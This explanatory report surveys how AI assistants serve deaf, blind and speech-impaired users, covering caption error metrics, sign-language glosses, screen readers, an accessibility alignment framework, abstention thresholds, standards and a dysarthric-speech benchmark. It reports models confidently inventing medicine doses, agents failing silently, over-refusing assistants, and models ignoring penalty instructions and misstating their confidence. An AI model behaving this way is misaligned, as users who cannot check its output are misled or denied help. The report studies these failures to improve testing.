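# Testing AI assistants for deaf, blind and speech-impaired users: speech recognition, captions, sign language and screen readers

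## The users, their tools and the assistant's place between them

An AI assistant for a disabled user converts information from a form the person cannot use, or can use only with difficulty, into one they can. It turns speech into text for someone who cannot hear it, a photograph into a spoken description for someone who cannot see it, and a short request into a series of clicks for someone who would need minutes to find the right button. Stenographers captioned live television before software could, and blind people used computers through synthetic speech long before chatbots existed, but a single product can now handle a wider range of tasks. Multimodal models, which are language models that also take in images, audio or video, can describe a kitchen, read a letter and answer questions about both.

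Many disabled people use these products. WebAIM, a web-accessibility organisation, surveyed 1,780 screen reader users in July and August 2026 for its *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026). Of these, 60.1% said they commonly use AI to get image descriptions and 40.6% to get guidance through an online task. Only 8.2% chose none of the listed uses. WebAIM did not control its sample, so the percentages may not hold for blind people in general.

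### The users

Official counts of people with hearing loss differ by a factor of twenty because they measure different things. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that more than 1.5 billion people live with some hearing loss. WHO's *Deafness and hearing loss* (2026) lists 430 million people with disabling loss, meaning a loss of more than 35 decibels in the better ear, and WHO expects that number to pass 700 million by 2050. The United Nations (2026), citing the World Federation of the Deaf, reports more than 70 million deaf people, who between them use over 300 sign languages.

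Deaf and hard of hearing (DHH) people have quite different needs. Hard of hearing people, in WHO's definition, have a mild to severe loss and usually communicate by speech, with help from hearing aids, cochlear implants and captions. Deaf people mostly have a profound loss, and some of them sign. Over a quarter of people older than 60 have a disabling loss. Someone who lost their hearing at 70 can draw on a lifetime of English to read English captions, which someone who grew up signing may not be able to do. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, a study of live television captions, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) report that seven of the eight of them are deaf or hard of hearing and that half use written English as a second language. Such readers have to follow even a perfect caption in their second language before it scrolls away.

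WHO's *Blindness and vision impairment* (2023) reports that at least 2.2 billion people have impaired near or distance vision. That total is of little use here because it includes 826 million people with untreated presbyopia, the loss of near focus that comes with age, and reading glasses would help most of them more than any assistant. Narrower estimates for 2020 are about 43 million blind people and 295 million with moderate or severe vision impairment. The International Agency for the Prevention of Blindness (IAPB) still bases its atlas of sight loss on modelled estimates from that year.

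"Blind" also covers a wide range of sight. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks. Some had no light perception, some could tell light from dark, and others had lost the centre or the edge of their visual field but could still make out part of a screen. Some blind people are also deaf or hard of hearing, including 115 (6.5%) of WebAIM's respondents. They can't read a caption on the screen, and those who also can't hear a description read aloud are left with braille.

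People with speech disabilities are the hardest to count. *Quick Statistics About Voice, Speech, Language*, from NIDCD, the US institute for research on deafness and communication disorders, reports that 17.9 million American adults had a voice problem within a year, but that it lasted a week or longer for only about 9.4 million. More than 3 million Americans stutter. About 2 million have aphasia, a loss of the ability to use or understand language, which differs from unclear speech and calls for different help. These figures cover only the US, and some come from a 2012 survey, so they are not a sound basis for worldwide estimates.

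Much of the testing of speech recognition concerns dysarthria, impaired control of the speech muscles, which can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) or a stroke. Alsayegh and Masood (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, cite an estimate of 170 cases per 100,000 people. Depending on the cause, the speech may have some mix of blurred consonants, distorted vowels, a nasal tone, odd stress and an uneven pace. The pattern tends to be fairly stable in people with cerebral palsy, but ALS often makes speech worse over time, so software that recognizes a person's speech accurately may not do so months later.

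### Speech recognition and captions

Automatic speech recognition software turns speech into text. A conventional recogniser works mainly from the sound, while a multimodal model can draw more heavily on how likely each sentence is. This may help it identify a slurred word, but it may also lead it to replace an unusual word with a common one that the speaker never said.

The text has two different uses. For a speaker with a motor impairment, who may be unable to type, voice control can be the best or only way to operate a device. For a deaf viewer, the text is a caption. American broadcasters used to produce live captions by having a stenographer type them, having a trained "voice writer" repeat the programme's words into recognition software, or feeding the presenter's script straight into the captions. Over the past decade, automatic recognition has replaced much of the stenography and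 re-speaking, and many viewers have complained about the quality.

Caption delay matters as well as wording. Captions on live American television typically arrive 7 to 12 seconds after the speech, according to Thompson and colleagues. They used an average delay of two seconds to model automatic captions. A viewer who depends on captions has to read them while watching the picture, and with a ten-second lag the text often doesn't match what is on screen.

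The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate. One lines up the software's output with the words actually spoken and counts the substituted words (*S*), the missing or deleted words (*D*) and the inserted words (*I*). With *N* for the number of words spoken,

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a pharmacist says "take two tablets after lunch", which is five words. If one recogniser writes "take ten tablets after lunch", it has made one substitution, so its word error rate is 1/5, or 20%. If another writes "take two tablets after the lunch", it has made one insertion and its rate is also 20%, even though the first error could poison someone and most readers would skip over the second. The rate can also exceed 100%, because a recogniser can insert any number of words. If a person says "stop" and the software writes "it's hot", one substitution and one insertion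 against a single spoken word make 200%.

Alsayegh and Masood make the same complaint with another pair of words, noting that the word error rate penalises a swap between "medicine" and "medication" as much as one between "medication" and "celebration". The rate also leaves out punctuation, speaker labels and notes of background sounds, all of which a deaf viewer may need. It remains in use because computing it requires only a correct transcript. Other caption metrics weigh errors by severity but take more labour. It is sensible to read a quoted rate as a count of wrong words and then check which words they were.

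### Sign languages

Captions give deaf people the words of a spoken language, but sign languages are full natural languages with their own grammars. The UN disability convention gives them equal status with spoken languages. Sign languages also differ from one another, so a tool built for American Sign Language (ASL) may do badly on another sign language.

In ASL, the place and movement of a sign can show who does what to whom, while non-manual markers, made with the face, head and torso, add further information at the same time (Zhang, Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues, 2025, *Towards AI-driven Sign Language Generation with Non-manual Markers*). For example, shaking the head negates the sign it accompanies, and raising the eyebrows while tilting the head forward turns a sentence into a yes/no question.

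Researchers often write signs down as glosses, with one written label per sign. Zhang and colleagues gloss "Do you commute to work by bike?" as IX-2p, TEND, COMMUTE, WORK, BICYCLE, where IX-2p stands for pointing at the person addressed. The signer's eyebrows mark the sentence as a question, and without them the same signs mean "You commute to work by bike." The glosses don't record the eyebrows, so a system that passes on only the glosses loses the question. Zhang and colleagues therefore had their system predict non-manual markers, such as eyebrow movements, alongside the glosses, turn both into a moving skeleton, and then generate video of a signer. Software that translates video of signing into text has the same problem if it tracks only the hands, because it can't tell the question from the statement.

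### Screen readers, description apps and agents

Most blind people who use a computer do so through a screen reader, software that speaks the interface aloud or sends it to a braille display. The common ones are JAWS, NVDA and Apple's VoiceOver. The user controls the screen reader from the keyboard and gets one item at a time, so they have to navigate to a price on the right of the page that a sighted person can see at a glance.

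On a long web page, 67.8% of WebAIM's respondents first jump from heading to heading, and only 9.7% read the page through. Jumping between headings works only if the screen reader can recognise them. It gets this information from the accessibility tree, a machine-readable list of the controls on a page or in a program, with the name, role and state of each. A well-made entry lets the screen reader announce "Remember me, check box, not checked". If the developer gave an icon no name, the user may hear just "button". Even when the labels are correct, a user can struggle to find a control several menus down.

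Low-vision users often use high contrast or magnification, which shows a small part of the screen at a large size. Habits vary even among people who use the same tool. In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday computer tasks. The sighted group mostly used the mouse and the blind and low-vision group mostly used the keyboard, but some people in the latter group moved through the controls in sequence while others went straight to shortcuts.

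A screen reader is little help with pictures or the user's physical surroundings. Image-description apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI are made for these cases. The user takes a photo, hears a description and can then ask questions about it in a chat. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built a similar app with OpenAI's GPT-4o for a study that ran from October to December 2024. Their app sent the model each new question along with the photo and the whole conversation so far. Newer products accept live video. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), blind and low-vision participants walked through indoor and outdoor settings and asked ChatGPT about what the camera showed, while two researchers stayed beside them to step in if they were in danger.

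Computer-use agents can act on what is on the screen as well as describe it. The user asks for something in ordinary language, such as a table in a Word document. The agent takes a screenshot, often reads the accessibility tree as well, decides on a step, clicks or types, and checks the result. The tree helps because the exact position of a control is hard to work out from a picture alone. Screen readers use the same tree, but an agent can fall back on the screenshot when a button has no name.

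Agents work like sighted people, using a pointer on a visible screen, and a sighted user can watch and take over when something goes wrong. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues point out that blind users get very little of this feedback in a usable form. For *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had to build a separate accessible layer, OLLA, before eight blind people could give an agent commands, follow its progress and review its actions over three weeks of ordinary computer use.

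### Mediation in both directions

In all these cases the assistant carries information both to and from the user. Captions and descriptions convey sounds and images to the user. Speech recognition passes on the user's words, and an agent that clicks at a blind person's request carries out their instructions. A wrong description leaves the user with a false belief, whereas a wrong transcript attributes to the user words they didn't say but have to answer for.

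These tools also differ in who can notice an error. A dysarthric speaker who can see the screen will usually spot a recognition error. *Position* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a blind person who hears that a crossing is clear has no immediate means to confirm this before stepping out. The paper uses the term "accessibility alignment" for the fit between an assistant's behaviour and such limits. An agent works in both directions within a single task, first acting for the user and then reporting whether the action worked. A blind user who doubts the report has to check it with the screen reader, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. With automatic sign language interpretation, there may be nobody who can check, because a hearing doctor does not know what the patient signed and the deaf patient cannot hear the synthetic voice that speaks for them.

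Users also have to work to get an answer from the assistant. A blind person has to aim a camera at something they cannot see, and some of the photos in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study were too blurred or too close for anyone to answer the question. Participants asked follow-up questions in 375 of 551 diary entries, or 68%, and one wrote that it felt "like pulling teeth to get all of the information". The percentage partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers limited the first description to one sentence to encourage questions. A commercial app with longer descriptions might draw fewer questions, but the descriptions would take longer to hear.

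Speakers with dysarthria have to repeat themselves or try to speak in a way that the software accepts. Alsayegh and Masood note that many cannot do this, and that the alternative is to give up on voice input altogether. Deaf critics similarly object that gloves that translate signing make the Deaf signer wear equipment so that hearing people need not learn to sign. They also point out that the gloves register only a small set of handshapes and miss facial expressions.

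People stop doing this work when the results don't justify the effort. Some participants in Kodandaram and colleagues' study never trusted the agent with their banking, passwords or personal documents. Others stopped asking for certain kinds of task after repeated failures, and a few who had seen it fail at advanced formatting in Word avoided similar edits in OneNote. The 1,258 commands the researchers collected therefore include only tasks that participants still thought worth trying.

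## Specifying how an assistant should behave when its user cannot check it

Developers usually test an assistant by counting the tasks it completes or the questions it answers correctly. These counts don't measure what happens after a mistake. A sighted person who asks an app for the dose on a medicine box can check the answer by looking at the box, but a blind person may take the tablets without checking. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the term accessibility alignment, argue that this difference should change both what developers build and what they measure.

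### The accessibility alignment framework

In their full definition, an agent's objectives, behaviour and ways of interacting, and the criteria for evaluating it, should all be compatible with the abilities, constraints and lived experience of blind and visually impaired people. They treat this as a separate goal. A more capable model doesn't automatically meet it, nor does an app that passes every accessibility check on its buttons and menus.

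Hu and colleagues base their proposal on a review of 417 publications from 2012 to 2025, in which they found 778 instances of tasks where technology helps a blind or visually impaired person. Of these, 293 involve reading, 253 involve moving around safely, 141 are questions about a scene that serve some practical purpose, and 91 involve recognising or operating objects. The counts show what researchers have worked on, which may not be what blind people most often need. They also don't measure how often any assistant fails, although Hu and colleagues present the review as evidence that assistants do. Their evidence of failure comes from a few other studies, including the live-video trial of ChatGPT and a 2024 test of GPT-4o on short walking directions. Wrong guidance was common in the walking test, which included cases where the model should have detected that it had too little evidence.

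The authors name four "stressors" that set these tasks apart from ordinary use:

- The user often can't verify the output.
- Errors can be severe and irreversible.
- The user has to listen to the assistant while also attending to their surroundings.
- The camera picks up private things, such as medical records, the inside of a home or people passing by.

They then trace four kinds of failure to these conditions. In a silent failure, the agent acts on wrong information and gives no sign of doubt. In an overconfident hallucination, it fills a gap in the evidence with something plausible, such as a likely dose when the label is blurred. An agent with miscalibrated autonomy might book a ride to an unconfirmed address, or might ask the user too many questions about minor details. Cognitive overload comes from too much speech at the wrong moment, such as a long description while the user is crossing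 a road. Silent failures and hallucinations overlap, since a hallucinated dose that the user believes is both.

The four dimensions of accessibility alignment respond to these failures. Goal alignment redefines success, so reading a leaflet aloud doesn't count if the assistant gets the dose wrong. Interaction alignment concerns short, structured speech and ways to confirm or correct something without looking. Risk alignment means the assistant should respond to uncertainty with caution, such as by asking for more context, pausing or declining, and should collect as little private data as it can. Lifecycle alignment covers what happens after release, when an update can make a product worse without users noticing. It calls for logs, user feedback, safety tests before each update and a way to undo an update that fails them.

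To turn these aims into a product, the authors ask developers to write six documents before building anything. The authors work through two examples, navigation and medicine labels.

| Document | What it settles | For medicine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Task Card | What the tool is for and the conditions it must refuse | Folded leaflets and bottle labels, in varying light and dense type |
| Accessibility Success Specification | What counts as success, with safety margins and recovery from errors | Dose, frequency, contraindications and interactions are critical |
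| Interaction Contract | How the assistant speaks and when it asks for confirmation | Separate fields the user can move between, with high-stakes values confirmed |
| Risk and Uncertainty Policy | Which signs of doubt lead to which cautious action | Blur, hidden text or conflicting readings lead to a new photo, a pause or a pharmacist |
| Privacy Manifest | What the tool records, keeps and shares | Not worked out |
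| Autonomy Calibration Specification | How much the agent may do alone and how the user overrides it | Not worked out |

The gap on privacy is odd, given that a pharmacy label often carries the patient's name next to the name of the drug.

### Reading a medicine label

For the label reader, Hu and colleagues first list what the assistant must never do, which is confidently report a dose, frequency, contraindication, adverse effect, interaction or unit conversion that the photo doesn't support. If the assistant correctly guesses a hidden digit from what usually appears on such labels, it has still broken the rule, because the next guess may be wrong and the user can't tell a right guess from a wrong one.

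Software can, at least in principle, detect the triggers for caution, which include blur, covered text, a curved or folded package, tiny dense print, low confidence in a number, and two readings that disagree. Any of these should lead the assistant to ask for a new photo, present the text another way or pause. If it still can't verify a critical field, it should send the user to a pharmacist.

The choice of metrics matters most to someone evaluating such a product. If the software misreads only "0.5 mg" as "5 mg" in a 500-word leaflet, its word error rate is an excellent 0.2%, but the dose is ten times too high. The paper therefore proposes replacing overall accuracy with accuracy on the critical fields, the rate of hallucinations in those fields, and the share of retaken photos that solve the problem. It also proposes measuring the precision and recall of abstention, which means declining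 to answer or asking for better input because the evidence is too weak.

Suppose a tester photographs 100 labels and makes 20 of them unreadable. The assistant declines to read 25 of the labels, and 15 of those are among the unreadable 20. The precision of its refusals is 15/25, or 60%, and their recall is 15/20, or 75%. The ten needless refusals waste the user's time, but the five answers it gave for unreadable labels are dangerous. A tester needs both numbers, because an assistant that refused everything would have perfect recall.

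### An abstention threshold

Hu and colleagues don't say how much doubt should trigger a new photo. That depends on how bad an error would be compared with taking another photo, and on whether the user can catch the error. The following example uses invented figures.

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant has read the dose correctly. A new photo costs the user 1 unit of time and trouble, and the assistant then reads it correctly. An error that nobody detects costs 100. If the user can't check, answering now has an expected cost of 100(1 − *p*) and asking for a new photo costs 1, so the assistant should answer only if

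$$100(1-p) < 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.99$$

Now take a user who can check the answer at a cost of 0.1 and catches every error. If the answer is wrong, this user takes a new photo and checks again, which costs another 1.1. Going straight to a new photo also costs 1.1. The assistant should answer if

$$0.1 + 1.1(1-p) < 1.1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 0.09$$

So the same reading of the same label, 50% likely to be right, is a useful first guess for one person and a hazard for another. (If the user doesn't bother to check the second reading, the 9% becomes 10%.)

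Most blind users are somewhere in between. According to the literature review in *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people who make 3D models, blind users develop a range of strategies for checking AI output, but errors remain hard to detect without sight. If a check catches a fraction *c* of the errors, the same reasoning gives

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{1.1c + 100(1-c)}$$

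| Share of errors the user's check catches | Answer only if the reading is at least this likely to be right |
|---|---|
| All | 9% |
| Nine in ten | 91% |
| Half | 98% |
| None | 99% |

A check that misses one error in ten is much closer to no check than to a perfect one. A developer would be making a serious mistake by setting the same threshold for blind users as for sighted users on the grounds that blind users "have ways of verifying".

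The example assumes that one scale can measure both a minute's annoyance and an overdose, that the user acts on whatever the assistant reads out, and that the assistant's estimate of *p* is accurate. It also assumes that the new photo works, but a user who can't see what the camera is pointing at may take another bad one. If the assistant reads only 95% of new photos correctly and answers regardless, a retake has an expected loss of 6: 1 for the retake and an average of 5 for the remaining errors. Asking a pharmacist who always gives the right dose, at a loss of 5, is then better than a retake, and the assistant should answer by itself only when *p* is above 95%.

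The harm from an error also depends on which field is misread. If misreading a shampoo's brand is twice as bad as giving no answer, a 50% chance of being right is enough. The threshold rises to 99.9% if a wrong dose is 1,000 times as bad as no answer, so a single confidence setting for the whole app can't suit both.

### Whether models follow such a threshold

Researchers have tested the same arithmetic on language models, using exam questions instead of photos of medicine. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error loses *L* points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). In the label example, *L* is 99 when the user cannot check the answer.

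In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer and raised it as high as 100, but the models declined to answer barely more often. Even directly instructing them to decide based on their own stated confidence made almost no difference. The researchers then replaced the models' decisions with their own, made by applying a threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this raised the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash went from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to almost zero.

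Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't use it. Their results also support a more pessimistic reading. Even with the threshold enforced, all ten models scored below zero, which is what a program that declined every question would score. The models' stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 47 to 85 percentage points, and an outside threshold can do little when a model is wrong but reports 99% confidence. Reading a label is easier than a doctoral exam, so the models' confidence may be more accurate there, but someone has to measure that.

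Other results are more encouraging. The review *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, though not by the right amount. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and weighing the expected value. The review also cites a study in which models trained for one fixed penalty did better at high penalties than an outside threshold. A label reader, for which the stakes are always high, might therefore be easier to build than a general assistant that has to adjust to each question.

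With images, the wording of the option to decline can affect how often a model chooses it. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small vision-language models on scenes in fog and under water. When fog cut visibility to 7.8 metres, the smallest Qwen model declined to answer 85% of the questions if the option mentioned that the image was too unclear, but 53% if the option was "I don't know". Another model, Smol-2.2B, chose the option that mentioned an unclear image for 96% of the clear images, which would make it useless as an assistant.

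Strict thresholds can also make an assistant decline so often that it is of little use. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), whose experiments include the older model LLaVA-1.5, filtered claims about which objects were in a picture. To keep hallucinations to 5%, the filter could let through only 18% of the claims, and even with a 20% limit it let through only 40%. The paper proposes gathering more evidence before abstaining, for example by examining the image again, which somewhat improved the separation of true from false claims. Hu and colleagues' preference for a new photo over a bare refusal follows the same logic.

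### Two objections

Better general-purpose models may solve these problems without special effort. A model that misread one label in 100,000 would rarely need to decline to answer, and its users would lose little by trusting it. Hu and colleagues reply that performing well across many tasks is different from working within the limits of a particular group, and that a more confident and autonomous agent can be worse for people who can't detect its errors.

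They are right that the need to decline won't disappear. If a fold in the leaflet hides a digit, a stronger model can only make a better guess. Their doubt that general progress will teach models when to decline is less convincing, because the 778 task instances include no error rates and the studies they cite tested older systems. Kalai and colleagues offer a better reason for doubt. Most popular benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini got more than three quarters wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined. When Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each question twice and decline if the answers disagreed, all four made fewer errors but lost accuracy.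 A developer who judges by accuracy would reject that improvement. Developers could fix this scoring problem for everyone by stating penalties for wrong answers in the test, as Kalai and colleagues propose. General progress could then include much of what blind users need.

The other objection is that accessibility belongs to interface design, so the model can stay as it is. Hu and colleagues reply that the worst failures arise before anything reaches the interface, in how the agent weighs risks, how confident it is and how much it does without being asked. Their reply is right as far as it goes, because a screen reader can't announce uncertainty that the software never registered.

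Still, the objection has more merit than the reply suggests. Wang and colleagues improved results without changing the models, and rewording one option changed how often a small vision model declined. *Beyond Being Accurate* cites an experiment in which blind people became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored an image by touch, layer by layer, than when they read AI captions. Hu and colleagues themselves want the surrounding software to enforce caution rather than leave it to the model. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, who propose nine behaviours for visual assistants, would divide the work among model training, app design and the user's own settings, which seems closer to the truth than assigning it all to either side.

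A working example would make both disputes easier to settle, but none exists yet. Hu and colleagues describe their framework as a design proposal, leave the engineering choices open, and call for long-term trials and standard benchmarks. No study has compared a label reader built from the six documents with an ordinary one. Until one does, the framework is a good list of questions to ask a vendor, but the answers still need testing.

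### Extending the framework to deaf and speech-impaired users

Hu and colleagues write only about blind and visually impaired people. The rest of this subsection extends their framework beyond what they propose.

An assistant that produces captions, translates sign language or recognises speech must accurately convey what the person said or signed. This applies both to the words that reach a deaf person and to the words the assistant attributes to a deaf or speech-impaired person. It should not drop a "not", change a number or name, or report a consent or refusal that nobody gave. For example, software that misses a headshake might voice "I want the injection" for a signing patient who has just refused it.

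The assistant should also never rewrite silently, whether it swaps an unusual word for a likely one or makes a blunt remark polite. Some users will want rewriting. A person who stutters may be glad to have repetitions removed, and someone who types with great effort may want the software to expand a few words into a sentence. The assistant should therefore rewrite only when the user has asked for it, can review the result before anyone else sees it, and can get the original back.

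The same threshold rule applies here, but with different weights. A speaker with dysarthria who can read the screen has an easy and reliable check, so the software should show its best guess even when it is probably wrong, as long as it waits for approval before sending. A Deaf patient has no such check when a computer voices their signing aloud, so the software should follow the 99% rule or a stricter one. A written copy of the spoken output would help patients who read the language well. Repeating a phrase is much harder for a speaker with dysarthria than taking a new photo is for most people. If a repeat counts as 5 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold for a user who can't check falls from 99% to 95%. The threshold falls because repeating is tiring, and an assistant that offers a keyboard or a list of likely phrases might avoid the trade-off between tiring the user and risking an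 error.

Live captions leave no chance for a second attempt. If the system waits until it is certain of a word, the caption arrives too late, and if it leaves the word out, the viewer gets nothing in its place. The system could mark doubtful words as a compromise, but readers who are already struggling to keep up may not want extra symbols on the screen. Tests with deaf and hard of hearing viewers are needed to find out whether the marks help.

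### Independence, interdependence or control

An assistant that sends a blind user to a pharmacist has failed if the goal is for blind people to manage without help, but has succeeded if the goal is for them to get the right dose. Researchers in assistive technology have argued about the goal for years, and the choice affects what a test should count as success.

*From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) traces the older view, that assistive technology should help people do things alone, to rehabilitation engineering and to a 1988 US law that defined such technology by its effect on a person's functional capabilities. Researchers in this tradition counted completed tasks and errors. Bennett and colleagues challenged the view in 2018 with the idea of interdependence, which holds that disabled people, like everyone else, rely on others and are relied on in turn, and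 that technology can support this exchange rather than replace it. Critics add that independence is partly an illusion, since a power wheelchair needs paved roads, electricity and someone to repair it.

Aiming only for independence can leave a disabled person alone with work that others should share, such as checking a machine's output. Interdependence can force them to rely on a relative's schedule or an assistant's moods. After analysing 90 papers, Jang and colleagues conclude that researchers have been asking the wrong question. They propose "relational sovereignty", meaning that the disabled person decides when to act alone, when to involve others and on what terms. Using an app alone can also be a form of dependence if someone else has imposed it, as when a hospital replaces its interpreters with software.

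Their sample covers research on the social side of assistive technology and excludes purely algorithmic work, so it can't show that user control leads to fewer errors. User control is still the most useful of the three criteria here, because it implies that the user should choose the numbers in the threshold. One blind person may prefer to risk a wrong reading of a private letter rather than show it to a neighbour, while another would readily hand it over. The same principle favours agents that pause for the user's choice. But users can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing how often the assistant errs, so user control requires developers to report error rates honestly.

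Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives a reason why developers would owe users that honesty. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, makes decisions about another person's important interests when that person can't adequately protect themselves, and owes them loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Lange argues that the developer of an assistant takes on this role by designing it to seem to act for the user and inviting reliance over weeks or months. He doesn't discuss disability, but a blind person who has used the same app for a year fits his description closely. On his account, a developer has to tell users about material changes to the model, which would help with the silent decline that lifecycle alignment is meant to prevent. The argument depends on a lasting relationship, so it is weaker for a single photo in an unfamiliar app. Legal scholars have also long disputed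 whether digital companies are fiduciaries.

### What accessibility standards ask for

Canada has a national standard for this field, Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2, 2025). It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It covers a good part of what Hu and colleagues want done after release. Organisations must monitor real-world effects on disabled people, keep a public registry of harms and stop using a system that no longer meets accessibility or equity criteria. They must report performance separately for disabled people and aim for accuracy comparable to that for everyone else. They must also choose accuracy measures to suit the risks, and set thresholds for unacceptable harm together with national disability organisations. A Canadian buyer could use that last requirement to decide how heavily to count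 an undetected error.

To preserve user control, the standard also requires organisations to offer an alternative in which a human makes or supervises the decision, with similar availability, timeliness, cost and convenience. Under an explanatory note on sign language, deaf people must have a real option to refuse AI interpretation and request a human interpreter without penalty. Another note warns that replacing interpreters with AI can harm signers, particularly in courts and healthcare.

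No clause in Accessibility Standards Canada's standard requires a system to decline to answer when its evidence is weak, to report its uncertainty about an individual answer, or to reproduce faithfully what someone said or signed. The organization chose to specify processes and outcomes because needs vary and the technology changes quickly, and it plans more precise guidance. But the standard's rights to complain, contest a decision or switch to a human are of little use to someone who doesn't know that anything went wrong, such as a blind person whose assistant confidently misread a label.

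OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026), non-binding guidance that supports the Canadian standard, comes closer to specifying this behaviour. It recommends detecting cases unlike those a system learned from and routing them to a human, and it suggests safeguards that alert users when a system can't reliably answer a kind of question. Dysarthric speech is a clear example of such a case. However, the guidance covers systems that make decisions about people or give advice that informs a decision, so it would apply more easily to a medicine reader than to live captions.

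European rules mostly reach AI through general accessibility law. In *EU AI Act*, the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that Article 16(l) of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to comply with the EU's two main accessibility directives. The EU expects to give legal effect to a new version of EN 301 549, the technical standard behind those directives, on 16 December 2026, according to Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026). The main change is a move to a newer edition of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. These guidelines deal with whether people can perceive and operate content, so an app that clearly reads out the wrong dose could still fully satisfy them.

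W3C, which publishes those guidelines, is drafting a document on AI and accessibility. According to the minutes of its *RQTF meeting* (2026) in April, participants agreed that users would have to allow for hallucinations, and one named "critical acceptance and vigilance" as the key terms. Another remarked that the mistakes "will not be obvious", which is a good reason not to rely on vigilance. OCAD University warns that even human reviewers stop paying attention when a system is usually right, and suggests adding fake cases with known errors to keep them alert. Blind users have less information than those reviewers with which to spot errors. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' diary study, participants had high trust in the app even though its accuracy varied considerably between situations.

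## Measuring speech recognition on impaired speech

The right threshold for asking a speaker to repeat something depends on how often the software mishears that person. Published error rates seldom show this, because most come from typical speakers. Alsayegh and Masood put the word error rate of current recognisers below 5% on typical speech. When they tested eight commercial services on people with severe dysarthria, all eight services had word error rates above 51%.

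### Choosing the recordings

The choice of recordings can matter more than the choice of software. *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025) tested Whisper, OpenAI's freely available recogniser, on healthy people naming things one word at a time. The medium-sized version had a word error rate of 90.9%, compared with 2.9% in earlier work on healthy people speaking continuously. A recogniser uses neighbouring words to work out an unclear one, which it can't do when a word is spoken alone. A good score on sentences is therefore weak evidence that a product will understand "stop" or "yes" said alone.

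Older collections of dysarthric speech are limited. UA-Speech contains only isolated words, and Nemours consists mainly of nonsense sentences built on one pattern, so neither is suitable for testing whether speech recognition preserves the meaning of a message. TORGO, which Alsayegh and Masood used, has meaningful sentences but few speakers. The Speech Accessibility Project is much larger, but Alsayegh and Masood couldn't get approval to use it in time.

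TORGO's speakers mostly read from prompts, some of which come from the "Grandfather Passage", a text speech therapists have used for decades. A multimodal model was probably trained on that text and may be able to fill in a slurred line from memory, which it couldn't do with a new message to a care worker. If so, TORGO results would overestimate how well the model recognizes impaired speech.

Spontaneous speech is harder to recognize, even when the speaker has no impairment. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), people described a picture in their own words. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for the control group. Without the control group, a reader might have attributed the whole 38.4% to aphasia. Error rates for individual people with aphasia ranged from 5.1% to 102%.

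Testers should group speakers by severity, ideally using a clinical assessment, and report each speaker's result. Counting hesitations is not an adequate substitute for assessing severity. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) compared 13 speakers, and the one who hesitated or repeated himself most often had a fairly average number of recognition errors.

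### Eight services on the TORGO corpus

The TORGO corpus has recordings of eight North American English speakers with dysarthria, five with cerebral palsy and three with ALS. Alsayegh and Masood used the head-mounted microphone recordings and excluded utterances shorter than three words, which left 732. Two speakers with mild dysarthria contributed 195 of these, two with moderate dysarthria 253, and four with severe dysarthria 284. The severity labels come from the corpus, not from a standard clinical assessment, so "severe" means severe compared with the other speakers.

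On 17 and 18 September 2025 they sent every utterance to four conventional recognisers and four multimodal models, using default settings and no training on the speakers' voices. Before scoring, they put the output and the correct transcript into the same format, so that "93" matched "ninety-three". The table gives average word error rates. Its last column shows the averages for the severe speaker each service recognised best and the one it recognised worst.

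| Service | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe speakers, best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% | 36% and 65% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% | 41% and 70% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% | 53% and 79% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% | 55% and 76% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% | 48% and 75% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% | 53% and 82% |
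| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% | 50% and 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% | 58% and 87% |

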